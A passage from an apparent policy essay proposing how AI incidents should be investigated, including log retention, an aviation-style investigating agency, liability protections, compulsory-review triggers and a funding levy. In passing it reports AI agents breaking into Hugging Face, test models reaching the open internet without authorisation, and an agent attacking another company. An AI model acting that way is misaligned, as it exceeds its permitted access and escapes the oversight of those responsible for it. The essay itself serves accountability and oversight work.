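| Make it easier to attribute agents | Hugging Face might have known sooner whose agents had broken in |
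| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators might have had exact times for the agents' actions, which they had to reconstruct |
| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI would have had less to fear from openness |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Someone outside would have judged whether the repairs worked |

Preserving data may be the most urgent of these. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic searched its records for tests in which models had reached the open internet without authorisation. The company discovered one case from January only in August, and nobody would have found it if the test logs had been deleted after six months. Users' conversations need shorter retention limits to protect privacy, but logs of a model attacking a practice target seldom contain private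 information.

Hoefer explains that under the voluntary federal practices from October, developers should also preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and find the root cause before a system resumes work.

### The air-accident model

In September, experts called for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). The obvious model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents. It decides what to examine, can demand records, and publishes the probable cause and its recommendations. It can't fine an airline or change a rule, but the Transportation Department must answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days and publicly explain any it doesn't follow.

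Airlines and manufacturers lend engineers to the National Transportation Safety Board because those engineers know the aircraft best, but the companies' lawyers and insurers can't take part. A body investigating AI harms could borrow a developer's engineers on the same terms.

The comparison with aviation is weaker at the start of an investigation. An airliner crash is obvious, but the only record of an AI incident may be a few lines in a developer's logs. Investigators of AI incidents therefore depend on reporting duties and need the power to order a search of the logs. They do have one advantage over aviation investigators, which is that they can run the model again under the same conditions if the developer has kept a working copy.

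### Secrecy and liability

Developers object that investigators would expose trade secrets. OpenAI had real concerns about this, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning in the published report, although the private version had over 100. The solution is to let investigators see everything but publish less. If the developer and the investigators disagree about a passage, a judge or regulator should decide, because a company that can remove whatever it calls secret will eventually remove passages that are merely embarrassing.

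The other objection is that companies that report candidly expose themselves to lawsuits. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, recommends protecting companies from liability for taking part in a reporting system and punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting.

Such a promise has to be narrow, because if it covered the incident itself, a developer could escape a lawsuit over a death by reporting the death promptly. Aviation law has a better rule, under which nobody can use the Board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, but the victims' families can still obtain the facts and hire their own experts. An investigator's conclusions about an AI incident could have the same protection, while the logs remained available to a court.

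Some companies would prefer to organise outside review themselves. OpenAI has proposed a voluntary system for publishing incidents, with outside auditors for complex cases. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, told Curi that such efforts are good but depend only on the companies' "goodwill". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a joint standards body that would test models before release. The idea comes from an essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body overseen by a government agency. Without similar oversight, the developers would be choosing who tests their models.

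### When outside review should be compulsory

A developer has a conflict of interest in almost every complaint, because admitting a mistake costs money or invites a lawsuit. This can't be sufficient grounds for compulsory review, or every wrong date would qualify. It should be enough when the case also has one of these features:

| Feature | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Someone dies after staff decided not to refer a threat, or an agent attacks another company | Full investigation |
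| Irreversibility | The developer plans to delete the logs or the model involved in an incident | A hold on deletion until the investigator has what it needs |
| A repeated pattern | An audit finds that staff wrongly dismissed one in ten reports about self-harm | A larger audit, then an investigation if the rate doesn't fall |

The pattern rule covers harms that look minor individually. A single wrong answer from a pharmacy's AI assistant may not justify an investigation, but the fiftieth report of the same fault shows that the developer's own repairs have failed.

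Individual appeals need a lower bar for outside review, and the workload looks manageable. About 50,000 people lost an appeal to Anthropic in the second half of 2025. If 2% of them had gone to an outside body and each case had taken two hours, two full-time reviewers could have handled all the cases.

Whoever does this work needs legal powers that METR and Appeals Centre Europe lack:

- to choose its own cases, dates and questions;
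- to obtain files, question staff in private and run the model involved;
- to publish without the company's approval, apart from secrets that a judge or regulator agrees to protect;
- to fine a company that withholds evidence;
- to demand a public answer to each recommendation by a fixed date.

Appeal rulings on accounts and dismissed reports should also bind the company unless it goes to court. Otherwise a developer can withhold the file, as the platforms did with suspensions.

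Funding, like personal ties, can compromise a review body's independence. Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board and now charges platforms a fee for each case, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. The fee gives platforms a reason to make fewer mistakes, but the Centre also earns more when it attracts more disputes. AI developers could instead pay into a common fund, which would give the appeals body a fixed budget.

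A compulsory levy that rises with a developer's revenue should fund investigations and audits, so that no company can cut off the money after a harsh report. The computing for ten investigations a year, each using as much as METR's, would cost a modest sum of about $4 million, with salaries on top. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $500 million in revenue, the level above which California's fines apply, would raise $500,000, enough to cover the computing for one investigation.
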